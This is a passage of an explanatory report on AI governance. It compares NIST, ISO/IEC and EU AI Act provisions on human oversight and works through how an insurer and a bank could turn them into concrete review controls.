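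The table has other errors. The row for MAP 1.4 lists "B.2.2 Customers", but B.2.2 is about the AI policy and customers come under B.10.4. The row for MAP 1.5 calls Clause 6.1.1 "Objective" when its title is "General". GOVERN 5.2 appears twice with different entries. A person with a copy of the standard could correct these in a few minutes, but software that imports the table would not detect them. For MAP 1.4, it would send the insurer to the AI policy if it read the clause number, or to customer relationships if it read the title.

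### What a plain crosswalk leaves out

Even with every label corrected, the table would show only that two provisions are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for recording how provisions are related. The method is for cybersecurity and privacy, but Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan expect it to work for other subjects.

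One of their methods borrows five relationship types from set theory:

- **Equal:** A and B have the same content, though not necessarily the same words.
- **Subset of:** B contains everything in A and more.
- **Superset of:** A contains everything in B and more.
- **Intersects with:** A and B overlap, but each has content that the other lacks.
- **No relationship:** A and B do not overlap.

The person making the mapping must also choose a basis for the comparison. A syntactic comparison is based on wording, a semantic one on meaning, and a functional one on what happens when people carry out the two provisions. The choice can change the result. Scarfone and colleagues compare two nearly identical sentences on managing identities and credentials, one of which has "users" where the other has "individuals". The sentences intersect syntactically but are semantically equal, provided that the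 two words mean the same thing in their respective documents.

The functional comparison is probably the most useful for oversight. A documented shutdown procedure and a tested shutdown switch may look similar in writing, but they have very different results when the system goes wrong.

Most of the pairs in the three rows would probably be labeled "intersects with". For instance, MAP 3.5 and B.8.2 both concern what an overseer needs to know, but MAP 3.5 also covers the assessment of oversight processes, and B.8.2 covers information for users in general. Apart from "no relationship", this is the least informative of the five labels, because it leaves out what the two provisions have in common. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory types mainly for documents whose provisions rarely have this relationship, such as two versions of the same standard.

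Their alternative is to record whether one provision supports another. The supporting provision may be an example of how to achieve the other, an integral part of it, or something that must come before it. In the insurer's row for MANAGE 2.4, B.9.4 would be labelled as coming before MANAGE 2.4, and B.8.2 could be labelled as supporting it by telling users what to do when the system fails. The manager could then see that the company still had to set up the shutdown itself. The method also labels provisions that contradict each other, which a plain crosswalk would list like any other pair.

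Anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a plain crosswalk by deleting the labels, but adding them back requires an expert to reread every pair. For this reason, Scarfone and colleagues advise the makers of plain crosswalks to state whom the table is for and why someone would use it, which Microsoft's table does not do. They also advise having other experts review a sample, which might have caught the problem with "Management review inputs".

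Matching frameworks by category can also miss matches for individual subcategories. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which INCITS/AI supplied in August 2025, matches the AI RMF's 19 categories, rather than its 72 subcategories, to a draft standard on impact assessment. It leaves eight categories blank, including all four under MANAGE. GOVERN 3 is also blank, probably because its heading is about workforce diversity. As a result, the crosswalk gives no match for GOVERN 3.2, on oversight roles, even though the draft standard has a clause on allocating responsibilities.

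The other blanks are useful because they show readers where not to expect help. Microsoft's table has an entry for all 72 subcategories, which seems too lenient given that different bodies wrote the two documents for different purposes.

### Merging obligations in transport

Some papers go further than a crosswalk and replace related provisions with a single one. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) does this for intelligent transportation systems, such as driver assistance in cars, pedestrian detection at junctions and central traffic management. It extracts 55 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the EU AI Act and 62 from the NIST AI RMF, then reduces the 154 to 12 "unified controls". Most of the 12 are broad objectives that an operator would still have to turn into checkable measures. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) proposes a single taxonomy for the same three texts.

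Butt and colleagues first labelled each obligation by subject, type, evidence and stage of the system's life. They then applied three tests to each pair of candidates:

1. **Intent:** Do both obligations require the same action on the same thing, such as a dataset or an oversight mechanism? If not, they stay separate.
2. **Evidence:** Would one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either obligation? If not, the two can still merge, but the unified control needs more than one document.
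3. **Strictness:** Would everything that satisfies one obligation also satisfy the other? If this is true in one direction only, the stricter obligation sets the standard. If it is true in neither direction, the unified control includes the demands of both.

The strictness test is a functional version of the subset and superset relationships in NIST IR 8477. It compares the sets of arrangements that would satisfy each obligation, and the obligation with the smaller set is stricter.

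The paper's worked example is data quality. It starts with 12 obligations about datasets: four from ISO/IEC 42001, five from the EU AI Act and three from the NIST AI RMF. The intent test split them, because checking that data are complete is a different action from looking for unfair bias. Article 10 of the EU AI Act was the strictest of the obligations on quality. According to the paper, an operator that satisfies it also satisfies the ISO controls on data. The result was two unified controls, with one report as evidence for both.

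### Why oversight merged less well

On human oversight, Butt and colleagues observe that Article 14 of the EU AI Act specifies in detail how people must be able to intervene, while ISO/IEC 42001 calls for documented management of oversight. A road authority could have a working stop button without a written procedure, or the reverse. Because neither obligation covers the other, Butt and colleagues kept the demands of both.

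The transport mapping has two unified controls for human oversight. "Human Oversight Design" draws on GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 3.5, and "Override & Intervention" draws on MANAGE 2.4. Microsoft's crosswalk blurs this distinction by giving MAP 3.5 and MANAGE 2.4 nearly the same entries. The transport mapping is the better starting point for building controls, although it still combines overriding a single output with stopping the whole system.

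The paper also reports how poorly oversight merged. Its 15 oversight obligations became two controls, a cut of 87%, while 53 risk management obligations also became two, a cut of 96%. Oversight has the smallest cut of any subject with more than one control, though data governance and accuracy are only a percentage point higher. Supply chain, which has one control, has a cut of 83%.

This figure is weak evidence that oversight obligations are hard to merge. The percentage depends only on the number of obligations at the start and the number of controls at the end. Two obligations that fail the strictness test in both directions still merge into one control, so the conflict between Article 14 and ISO/IEC 42001 cannot have lowered the percentage. Oversight has two controls because designing oversight and intervening count as different actions under the intent test. The conflict itself is better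 evidence, because it meant that both sets of demands had to be kept.

The choice of 12 controls is also a matter of judgement. When Butt and colleagues tightened their intent test, they got 36 controls, none of which drew on all three texts. When they loosened it, they got eight, one per subject, and found no reason in their structural measures to prefer 12. They could have merged override with oversight design without worsening any of those measures. They kept the two separate because people design oversight before a system goes into use and intervene afterwards. That is a good reason, but their scores don't capture it. Two comparable libraries in their survey have 39 and 42 controls.

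### Vehicle, roadside and cloud

The most original part of UGAF-ITS is that it assigns each control to a tier: the vehicle, the roadside equipment or the central cloud service. Each control goes where someone can enforce it and where the evidence is produced. Oversight design and override matter most in the vehicle and at the roadside, since a driver who must take over cannot wait for a control room. Evidence in the vehicle includes override logs and a fallback plan. Risk assessment belongs in the cloud, where the operator can compare signals from many sites. Supplier vetting also belongs in the cloud.

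This arrangement does not determine who is accountable. Butt and colleagues imagine a junction where the system fails to detect a pedestrian. The carmaker blames the roadside data, the roadside supplier blames an update from the cloud, and the cloud operator blames the roadside settings. Each can show compliance with its own reading of one framework, and none has the complete record.

The matching method distinguishes between where a system runs, where the evidence arises, who can change the system's behaviour and who bears the legal duty. The tier determines the first two. The organisations have to declare the other two, and their answers can change without any equipment moving. For example, under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a road authority that retrains a purchased model on local traffic may take on the duties of a provider.

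When the company accountable for a model operates none of the tiers, the software flags ownership as ambiguous. This is more helpful than a guess because the parties then know they need a contract.

### Twenty documents in place of 37

The practical benefit of merging is less paperwork. Butt and colleagues list 37 documents that an operator would produce if it followed the three texts separately: 15 for ISO/IEC 42001, 12 for the EU AI Act and 10 for the NIST AI RMF. With the unified controls, an operator that used all three tiers would need 20 documents, 45.9% fewer. Sixteen of these would serve all three texts.

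The reduction depends heavily on the list of 37, which is based on the authors' judgement of what a separate programme would produce. It would be 39.4% with a list of 33 and 51.2% with a list of 41. The authors publish the list so that others can change it.

They also ran their software on four invented deployments. It cut the number of documents by 45.9% for both an urban junction with 12 AI components, three owners and all three tiers, and a highway corridor with seven components. The number fell from 36 to 18 for a bus corridor without AI in the vehicles, and from 16 to 12 for a rural junction with two roadside components. Having one tier fewer reduced the bus corridor's starting total by only one document, because most of the documents belong to the organisation rather than to any vehicle or junction.

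The software also reports that, with all three tiers in use, the unified controls cover an average of 91.7% of the obligations selected for extraction. For the NIST AI RMF, they cover 55 of the 62 selected obligations, or about 76% when measured against all 72 subcategories.

No transport operator supplied data for the four deployments or reviewed them, and no auditor has tried the resulting documents. The paper acknowledges this and states that its results do not show readiness for compliance. No one outside the team checked how the obligations were classified, but the team plans to have two practitioners independently classify a sample of 30.

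### Missing accountability and a missing annex

Butt and colleagues included 62 NIST subcategories and left out ten. They describe the ten as organisational profiling, under GOVERN 1 and GOVERN 2, and stakeholder engagement, which they see as setting the context for governance and coming before any control. But GOVERN 2 contains the accountability provisions, including GOVERN 2.3 on the responsibility of executive leaders. These provisions are more than context for oversight, because someone senior has to give the person overseeing a system the authority to stop it.

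It is also hard to tell exactly which ten subcategories were left out. GOVERN 1 and GOVERN 2 have ten between them, which would account for every omission and leave none for stakeholder engagement, yet the catalogue of unified controls cites GOVERN 1.3 to 1.5 as sources. GOVERN 2.1 appears in the list of 37 documents as a record of roles and accountability, but it is not marked as evidence for any of the 12 controls. ISO/IEC 42001 brings back some of this content, because the record of roles under Clause 5.3 is counted as evidence for risk assessment. The catalogue does not cite GOVERN 2.3.

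A more basic problem is that some of the ISO references are to sections that do not exist. For the two oversight controls, the catalogue cites sections A.15.1 to A.15.4 of Annex A, but the annex stops at A.10, as the compliance vendor Vanta confirms in its guide *ISO 42001 requirements*. Across the catalogue, half of the 12 unified controls cite sections between A.12 and A.18. Other references are to real sections on the wrong subject. For example, the catalogue cites A.9 for accuracy, but A.9 is about the use of AI systems.

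The paper's main example of a conflict contrasts Article 14 of the EU AI Act with "Annex A.15" of ISO/IEC 42001. The standard has no A.15, so nobody can check the ISO half of the comparison as written. A reader could substitute A.9.2, which requires an organisation to document its processes for responsible use. The conflict would probably remain, since a working stop button does not replace a documented process, but someone would have to repeat the strictness test with the actual text of A.9.2.

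The software reports 100% traceability in all four deployments but did not catch the error. It checks that every obligation in its own database links to a control and a document, and that the links work in both directions. An obligation labelled A.15 passes that check whether or not the standard contains an A.15. Before using the catalogue, an operator would have to look up every ISO reference in the standard.

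## Turning a clause into a working control

After finding the right provisions and confirming that every reference exists, the insurer's manager still has to write the control. "A senior handler reads every proposed refusal above £5,000 within two working days and may reverse it" is specific enough for an auditor, but two insurers could adopt it and treat claimants quite differently. One might hold the refusal letter until the handler has read the file, while the other sends it at once and has the handler read the file the next day. The control also doesn't specify what the handler sees, what happens if the handler is ill, or what records to keep.

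### Eight things to settle

An organisation has to settle eight parameters to turn a general clause into a working control. The right-hand column below gives one possible set of choices for the insurer.

| Parameter | Question | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Which outputs, in which use? | Proposed refusals of home insurance claims |
| Mode of oversight | What happens if nobody acts? | A refusal picked for review waits for a handler's signature |
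| Trigger | What sends an output to a person? | A value above £5,000, any flood claim, and a small random sample |
| Authority and competence | Who reviews, and what may they do? | Senior handlers who have passed a test on old files and may reverse a refusal alone |
| Information | What does the reviewer see? | Policy wording and the claimant's documents first, then the system's ground for refusal |
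| Time | How long for each file, and by when? | Six minutes on average, within two working days |
| Fallback | What if reviewers or the system are unavailable? | Unread refusals stay on hold; at 1,600 waiting files, trained staff from another team join in |
| Record | What would let an outsider check? | The proposed output, the final decision, the reviewer, the reason and the time spent |

Working down the table in order is easiest because the manager can't choose a trigger before knowing which decisions the control covers, or set a time limit before knowing what the reviewer has to read.

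A control usually covers only some of the decisions a system makes. The insurer's system can also send a claim to an investigator, which may delay payment for weeks. If the control covers only refusals, nobody checks those delays.

A trigger can come from the claim (its value or type), from the system (a low confidence score) or from outside (a complaint). Confidence scores are easy to use, but they miss errors that the system makes with high confidence. The insurer therefore also uses a random sample, which is its only regular source of information about refusals that no other trigger flags.

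Authority and competence share a row because each is of little use alone. A trainee with the power to reverse refusals is a weak safeguard, and so is an expert who can only send a memo. To test competence, AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether people notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could have real effects.

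The control needs two figures for time, the minutes for each file and the deadline for the decision. A deadline alone doesn't ensure care, because a handler who gets through 400 refusals in six productive hours will meet almost any deadline while spending an average of 54 seconds on each file.

The fallback has to cover missing reviewers as well as a stopped system, because staff fall ill far more often than supervisors switch systems off. AESIA recommends logging both the action the system proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. With both, the insurer can count how often people reverse the system's decisions. If it also logs when a handler opens and closes each file, it can find approvals that took only seconds.

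### What an impact assessment supplies

Some of these answers should come from the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. ISO/IEC 42005, a separate standard published in May 2025, gives guidance on how to do one but sets no requirements.

The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) defines a "sensitive use" as one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. This definition helps with the first parameter. Refusing a claim after a house fire is a sensitive use, while sorting the incoming post almost certainly isn't. The draft also has a clause on setting thresholds for sensitive uses and for restricted uses, which are those constrained by laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies.

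The assessment can also supply triggers and deadlines, because it covers whom the system affects and how it might fail. If the insurer finds that flood claimants often have to live elsewhere until it pays, it has a reason to send every refused flood claim to a handler and to put those claims first in the queue.

An assessment should also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which ISO/IEC define as use that the developer or provider did not intend but that can result from readily predictable behaviour by the intended users. The term arguably covers a tired handler who approves refusals without reading them, just as it covers customers who try to trick a system. If the insurer records that risk in its assessment, it has grounds for setting a minimum time per file or planting test cases.

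ISO/IEC 42005 is probably most useful for deciding when to review a control. The final draft advises organisations to consider a new assessment when there is a change in the system's intended use, users, data, performance, operating environment or legal setting, among other things. They should carry it out before they make the change. An insurer that wants to extend a system from burglary and fire claims to flood claims would assess the effects before the first flood claim arrives. A cut in the number of claims handlers could count as a change in the operating environment, although few managers would think of it as a change to an AI system.

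The clause on responsibilities covers who sets the scope of the assessment, finds the resources, consults the interested parties and reports the results. It doesn't assign anyone to oversee the system afterwards, though it is easy to misread that way. It mentions labour representatives among the people worth consulting, and they may know better than the project team how many files a handler can read in a day.

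Organisations may also screen their systems first and fully assess only those they class as high-risk. ISO/IEC advise organisations that do this to document what counts as high-risk. Screening saves a good deal of work, but the manager has to find the triggers and deadlines some other way for any system it excludes.

### What happens if the handler does nothing?

The mode of oversight has two familiar labels, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", but people distinguish between them in different ways. AESIA's guide does so by timing. In the guide, a human in the loop intervenes before every action, while a human on the loop intervenes afterwards and can reverse what the system has done.

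*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human oversight by the person's causal role in the decision. A person is in the loop, and has a constitutive role, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, and has a corrective role, if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

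The two definitions classify the handler differently if the insurer holds each refusal letter for 24 hours and then sends it automatically unless a handler has cancelled it. Under AESIA's definition, which depends on timing, the handler appears to be in the loop because they act before the letter goes out. According to Baum and Laux, the handler is on the loop because the letter goes out if they do nothing. The difference hardly matters on a quiet day, but when handlers open only half the files, the other claimants receive refusals that nobody has read. If each letter needed a handler's approval, those claimants would instead wait for a decision.

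The causal definition is better for writing a control because it reduces the choice of mode to a question that a software tester can answer. It also exposes a common configuration trick. Suppose the insurer requires a signature on every refusal but, to clear backlogs, releases any refusal that has waited five days. The policy still describes a gate, but the gate becomes a switch whenever the handlers fall five days behind.

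Older classifications tend to hide this break. Baum and Laux cite a well-known scale of automation on which the computer at level 5 acts if a person approves, and at level 6 gives the person a limited time to veto. The scale treats this as one more step towards autonomy, although the person's role changes in kind, from approving an action to stopping one.

The labels apply to a particular decision process, so one system can have several. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before the driver could react. At the insurer, a handler is in the loop for the refusals that go to review, and at most someone is on the loop for all other outputs. A policy that calls the claims system "human in the loop" is therefore wrong about most of what the system does.

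Baum and Laux also divide the on-the-loop role by when the correction takes effect:

- Synchronous: the person can still change the decision in question. A supervisor who watches live totals has this role, and so does one who checks a batch of letters each evening before the insurer posts them.
- Asynchronous: the person reviews past decisions and changes how the system handles later ones. A weekly audit belongs here.
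- Anticipatory: the person sets limits in advance, such as a ban on automatic refusals above £20,000, and can revise them in the light of results.

A weekly audit does not help a claimant who was wrongly refused unless somebody also reopens the claim. An insurer that relies on audits should therefore add a step for correcting the wrong decisions that the audits find.

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even at high volume, because the harm from an action may be hard to reverse. Baum and Laux argue, in effect, that a person who approves everything without judgement is no protection, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may do better. Both points seem right, and they apply to different failures. An insurer that requires human approval for decisions it can't easily undo also needs someone else to check whether the approvers ever reject any.

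Baum and Laux draw a further conclusion that is harder to accept. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations and intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks. Since such a person stands outside the process, they argue, oversight is always an on-the-loop role, and a handler who has to sign each refusal is part of the process instead. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not fit this neatly. Under the title "Human oversight", it forbids action on a remote biometric identification until at least two people have confirmed it, which is a gate. (Baum and Laux do state that they are not trying to interpret the Act's own terms.)

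Their practical advice doesn't depend on the definition. One person can hold both roles, but someone who has to keep the queue moving may lose the detachment needed to question the system. They suggest dividing the work into layers, with one person reviewing individual decisions, another looking for patterns and a third checking that the organisation meets its legal and internal requirements. At the insurer, the supervisor who tracks refusals by postcode should not be the manager whose bonus depends on claims closed per hour.

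They also ask whether a reviewer could reach the same judgement without the system. A handler who reads the policy and the claimant's documents could, but one who reads only the three sentences the system highlighted in a forty-page file depends on it for the judgement as well as the recommendation. For this reason, the insurer's control puts the system's ground for refusal last, although a handler in a hurry may well scroll straight to it.

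### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the oversight of high-risk systems between provider and deployer. Article 14 mostly covers the provider's part. Under the 2024 text, which AESIA quotes in full, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider either builds them into the system or identifies them for the deployer to carry out.

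The people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

1. Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

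This is far more detailed than MAP 3.5. It covers much of the information a reviewer needs and lists the ways a person can correct an output. A provider satisfies the fourth item by supplying a means of rejecting an output, but the handler also needs the employer's permission to use it.

Article 26 covers the deployer's side. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and use the system according to the provider's instructions. They must also ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise. Together, the two articles address authority, competence, information and part of the fallback, but leave organisations to set the trigger,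 the minutes per file and the number of reviewers.

The exception is the rule on remote biometric identification, for which the Act itself specifies the decision covered, the mode, the trigger (every identification on which the deployer wants to act) and the number of reviewers. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify the match. The rule sets no time limit, and it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

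The 2026 amendment to Article 4 weakened the separate duty on general AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A certificate from a general AI course is therefore poor evidence that a handler can recognise a wrong refusal.

### When the two articles apply

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, set two later dates:

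- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III lists.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they fall under the product laws in Annex I.

The main reasons given in the regulation are delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. For systems covered by certain product laws, the Commission may also limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where the product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, some of which may concern medical devices.

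Many systems will remain outside the rules for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Union counts from the first unit of a given type and model, so a company could buy an unchanged copy years later and that copy would still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private buyers have no final deadline.

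The two articles might never apply to the home insurer, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and a system for burglary and flood claims would probably fall outside it. The manager can still use the articles as a checklist, and a provider that also sells to users with high-risk systems may already have built the functions the articles require.

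### The draft standards

European standards are supposed to add the technical detail. In February 2026, VDE described the forthcoming EN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Since then, the drafters have moved human oversight to Part 3. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of Part 1 that went out for comment on 28 May 2026, covers only logging. Older guides that cite EN 18229-1 for human oversight, including AESIA's, therefore refer to the wrong part.

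DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition of the Part 3 draft. Its headings match the eight parameters more closely than anything in the NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. They include "reaction timeframe", "overload and conflict" and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft also has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. The insurer would benefit from treating the first three separately, because a handler who can override a refusal before it is sent may have no way to reverse it once the claimant has the letter.

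The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. None of these obviously covers a mandatory signature on every decision. The nearest heading is "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", in the part on remote biometric systems. An insurer that wants to require a signature may therefore have to write that part of the control itself. The standard is also aimed mainly at organisations that put systems on the market or into service, as the scope of CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* confirms, so a deployer will have to work partly from what its provider passes on.

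Part 1 of CEN's draft would require systems to log events automatically so that, among other things, deployers can monitor them. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the organisation would have to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. That is a better rule than a fixed number of months, because a wrongly refused claimant may not complain for a year. However, the draft's heading on "natural persons involved in review" again appears only under remote biometric systems, so a compliant log may not show what the insurer's handlers did.

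Neither part is final. DIN published the Part 3 draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN still listed it as a draft in November. CEN's provisional publication date for Part 1 is 30 May 2027, about six months before the first of the AI Act's new dates. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, systems that conform to it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

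To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If a draft gets a positive result at the comment stage, it can skip the formal vote, with the comments left for the next version. If Part 3 takes that route, a flaw that a hospital or insurer pointed out in September could still be in the first edition.

ISO/IEC 42105, the draft international guidance on human oversight, is at a similar stage. ISO/IEC opened a 12-week vote on the draft on 24 November 2025, and the German comment period closed on 16 February 2026. ISO/IEC do not appear to have published the final standard by early December. The standard will apply to any type of organisation and cover a system's whole life cycle.

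The draft extends an existing specification, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The specification covers how control passes from a system to a person, the cost of the transfer and how to deal with uncertainty during it. These are useful headings for a fallback plan. When the supervisor stops the claims system on Saturday night, some claims will be half processed. Before the handlers start again by hand, they need to know which letters have already gone out.

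### A claims queue in numbers

None of these texts would tell the insurer how many handlers to employ or how many errors they would remove. A rough calculation helps with both. Suppose the system produces 10,000 outputs a day, of which 200 are wrong. The triggers send 800 proposed refusals to handlers, and 120 of those are wrong. (The figures are invented.)

At six minutes each, the 800 files take 80 hours. A handler with six productive hours a day can read 60 files, so the insurer needs 14 handlers on duty. If claims arrive seven days a week and each handler works five days, the insurer needs about 20 employees, not counting holiday cover.

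Suppose the handlers catch 70% of the wrong refusals they see and mistakenly reverse 3% of the correct ones. The number of errors left at the end of the day is:

Remaining errors = W − cw + f(R − w)

Here W is the number of wrong outputs, R the number of outputs in review, and w the number of wrong outputs among those in review. The catch rate is c, and f is the rate at which handlers reverse correct outputs. With the insurer's figures, the formula gives 200 − (0.7 × 120) + (0.03 × 680) = 200 − 84 + 20.4, or about 136 errors, 32% fewer than without review.

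Of the 136 errors a day, 80 never went to review, 36 went to review but got past the handlers, and the handlers introduced about 20. More training could reduce the last two groups, but even perfect handlers would leave the first 80, so the insurer may prevent more errors by improving the trigger for review.

The next table varies only w, the number of wrong outputs that the triggers send to review. The number of files, the staff and both rates stay the same.

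| Wrong outputs among the 800 | Caught | Added by handlers | Remaining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 | 24 | 212 | +6% |
| 60 | 42 | 22 | 180 | −10% |
| 120 | 84 | 20 | 136 | −32% |
| 160 | 112 | 19 | 107 | −46% |
| 200 | 140 | 18 | 78 | −61% |

The first row shows what the insurer could expect if it chose the 800 files at random, since 2% of all outputs are wrong. Fourteen competent people would work all day and leave slightly more errors than there were at the start, because they would wrongly reverse 3% of the correct outputs, and those new errors would outnumber the ones they caught. With these rates, review starts to help once at least 33 of the 800 files are wrong. The random sample in the insurer's trigger should therefore be small. It is used to estimate how many errors the other triggers miss.

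The formula counts all errors equally, which the insurer may not want to do. Every case in this queue is a proposed refusal, so each of the 84 errors handlers catch would have denied a claimant money the insurer owed, while each of the 20 errors they add is a payment it did not owe. Anyone who thinks a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong payment should value the review at more than 32%.

The same figures show why the fallback matters. If illness leaves seven handlers, they can read 420 files a day, which leaves another 380 unread each evening. If a gate holds these refusals, the backlog passes 1,600 on the fifth day and the reserve staff join in. If the software instead releases unread refusals at the end of each day, it sends out about 57 wrong ones that a full team would at least have read.

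Time per file affects the catch rate, although the formula omits it. At three minutes a file, the insurer would need only seven handlers, but they would presumably miss more. To judge whether the saving justifies the extra misses, the insurer would have to measure its handlers' performance at both speeds. Standards for testing oversight were still under development when *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) appeared.

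## Banking

A US bank that uses software to decide on loans has more guidance to start from than the home insurer, which had to settle all eight parameters alone. The financial industry has expanded the NIST AI RMF into its own longer framework, and the federal supervisor of national banks has published a guide to what its examiners may look at. Neither text specifies which employee should review a refused loan or how long the review should last. The firmest rules on refused loans come from a 1970s consumer-credit law and cover the letter to the applicant.

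### The financial-services framework

The US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF) on 19 February 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. The industry did much of the work. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) counts more than 100 financial entities among the participants, from community banks to insurers, working under the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council. NIST and other agencies helped. The Cyber Risk Institute, a not-for-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, offers the result free of charge. (KPMG contributed to the framework and sells help with applying it, so its praise counts for little, but its account of the structure is detailed.)

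The council described the framework as "an operationalization" of NIST's framework, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

A bank starts with a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. The stage determines which rows of a matrix of risks and 230 "control objectives" apply to the bank. A guidebook explains how to use the questionnaire and the matrix, and a reference guide gives sample controls and evidence for every objective.

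The matrix keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds the objectives one level below them. In KPMG's example, GOVERN 1.1 requires that an organisation's legal requirements for AI be "understood, managed, and documented". The first objective under it, GV-1.1.1, requires the organisation to identify and monitor the relevant laws, regulations, contracts and sector requirements, and build them into its policies, procedures and operations. The organisation must also update its governance documents and verify that it still complies as the requirements change.

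The objective improves on the NIST sentence because it covers contracts as well as laws and requires more than one check. But it doesn't specify a person, interval or consequence, so it is still not a control that an auditor could check.

The sample controls come closer. The reference guide gives five for each objective, a total of 1,150, and four examples of evidence per objective. KPMG stresses that they are illustrative and not exhaustive.

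A bank would use the same three subcategories for human oversight, which are GOVERN 3.2 for roles, MAP 3.5 for oversight processes and MANAGE 2.4 for taking a system out of use. KPMG says each subcategory usually has three to five objectives, so a bank could expect about nine to 15 objectives and 45 to 75 sample controls for NIST's three sentences. KPMG also writes that the framework does not prescribe role-specific instructions, which matters most for GOVERN 3.2. A bank that works through every objective there may still have to decide whether a branch manager, an underwriter or a new recruit reads the refusals.

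The objectives are spread unevenly across the four functions.

| Function | NIST subcategories | Financial-services objectives | Objectives per subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | 19 | 81 | 4.3 |
| MAP | 18 | 47 | 2.6 |
| MEASURE | 22 | 59 | 2.7 |
| MANAGE | 13 | 43 | 3.3 |
| Total | 72 | 230 | 3.2 |

(The last column assumes that the industry left NIST's 72 subcategories as they were.)

GOVERN has 26% of the subcategories but 35% of the objectives. MAP, which includes the subcategory on human oversight, grew least. It averages 2.6 objectives per subcategory, so some of its subcategories must have fewer than the usual three. The number of objectives is a poor measure of rigour, since one good objective on reversing a decision would be worth ten on policy documents. Still, a disproportionate share of the extra detail went to GOVERN, which already covered policies, roles and culture,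 so a bank should not assume that its oversight of individual loans is three times better specified than before.

### What the framework takes from ISO and Singapore

The framework lists ISO/IEC 42001 as an "informative reference", one of several texts that KPMG says informed it. Others include the EU AI Act and guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore. This listing gives a bank no credit for its ISO certificate. The bank would still have to compare its Statement of Applicability with the objectives line by line, and matching them by clause number alone is risky, given the weaknesses of the NIST crosswalk. KPMG's list also mislabels AI RMF 1.0 as "NIST AI 600-1", which is the number of the generative AI profile.

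The list also includes SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, which regulators withdrew two months after the Treasury released the framework.

Under the draft guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore released for consultation in November 2025, financial institutions would assess the risk of each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. Assessing reliance separately is useful because a bank with only three underwriters left depends on its lending system even if its policy requires human review.

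### Four stages of adoption

The questionnaire covers six subjects: business impact, governance, deployment model, use of third-party AI, organisational goals, and the sensitivity and criticality of data. The bank compares its practices with a set of descriptions to determine which of four stages it is at. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* gives the number of objectives at each stage.

| Stage | Typical use of AI, after KPMG | Objectives that apply | Added at this stage |
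|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | None in critical functions or business decisions | 21 | 21 |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks, without sensitive data or outside users | 126 | 105 |
| Evolving | Drives some outcomes, but no critical business decisions | 193 | 67 |
| Embedded | Autonomous decisions in critical functions, with sensitive data | 230 | 37 |

Scaling the work in this way is sensible for a small bank that uses AI to tidy up meeting notes. But it ties the work to the organisation's stage, even though the harm comes from a particular system.

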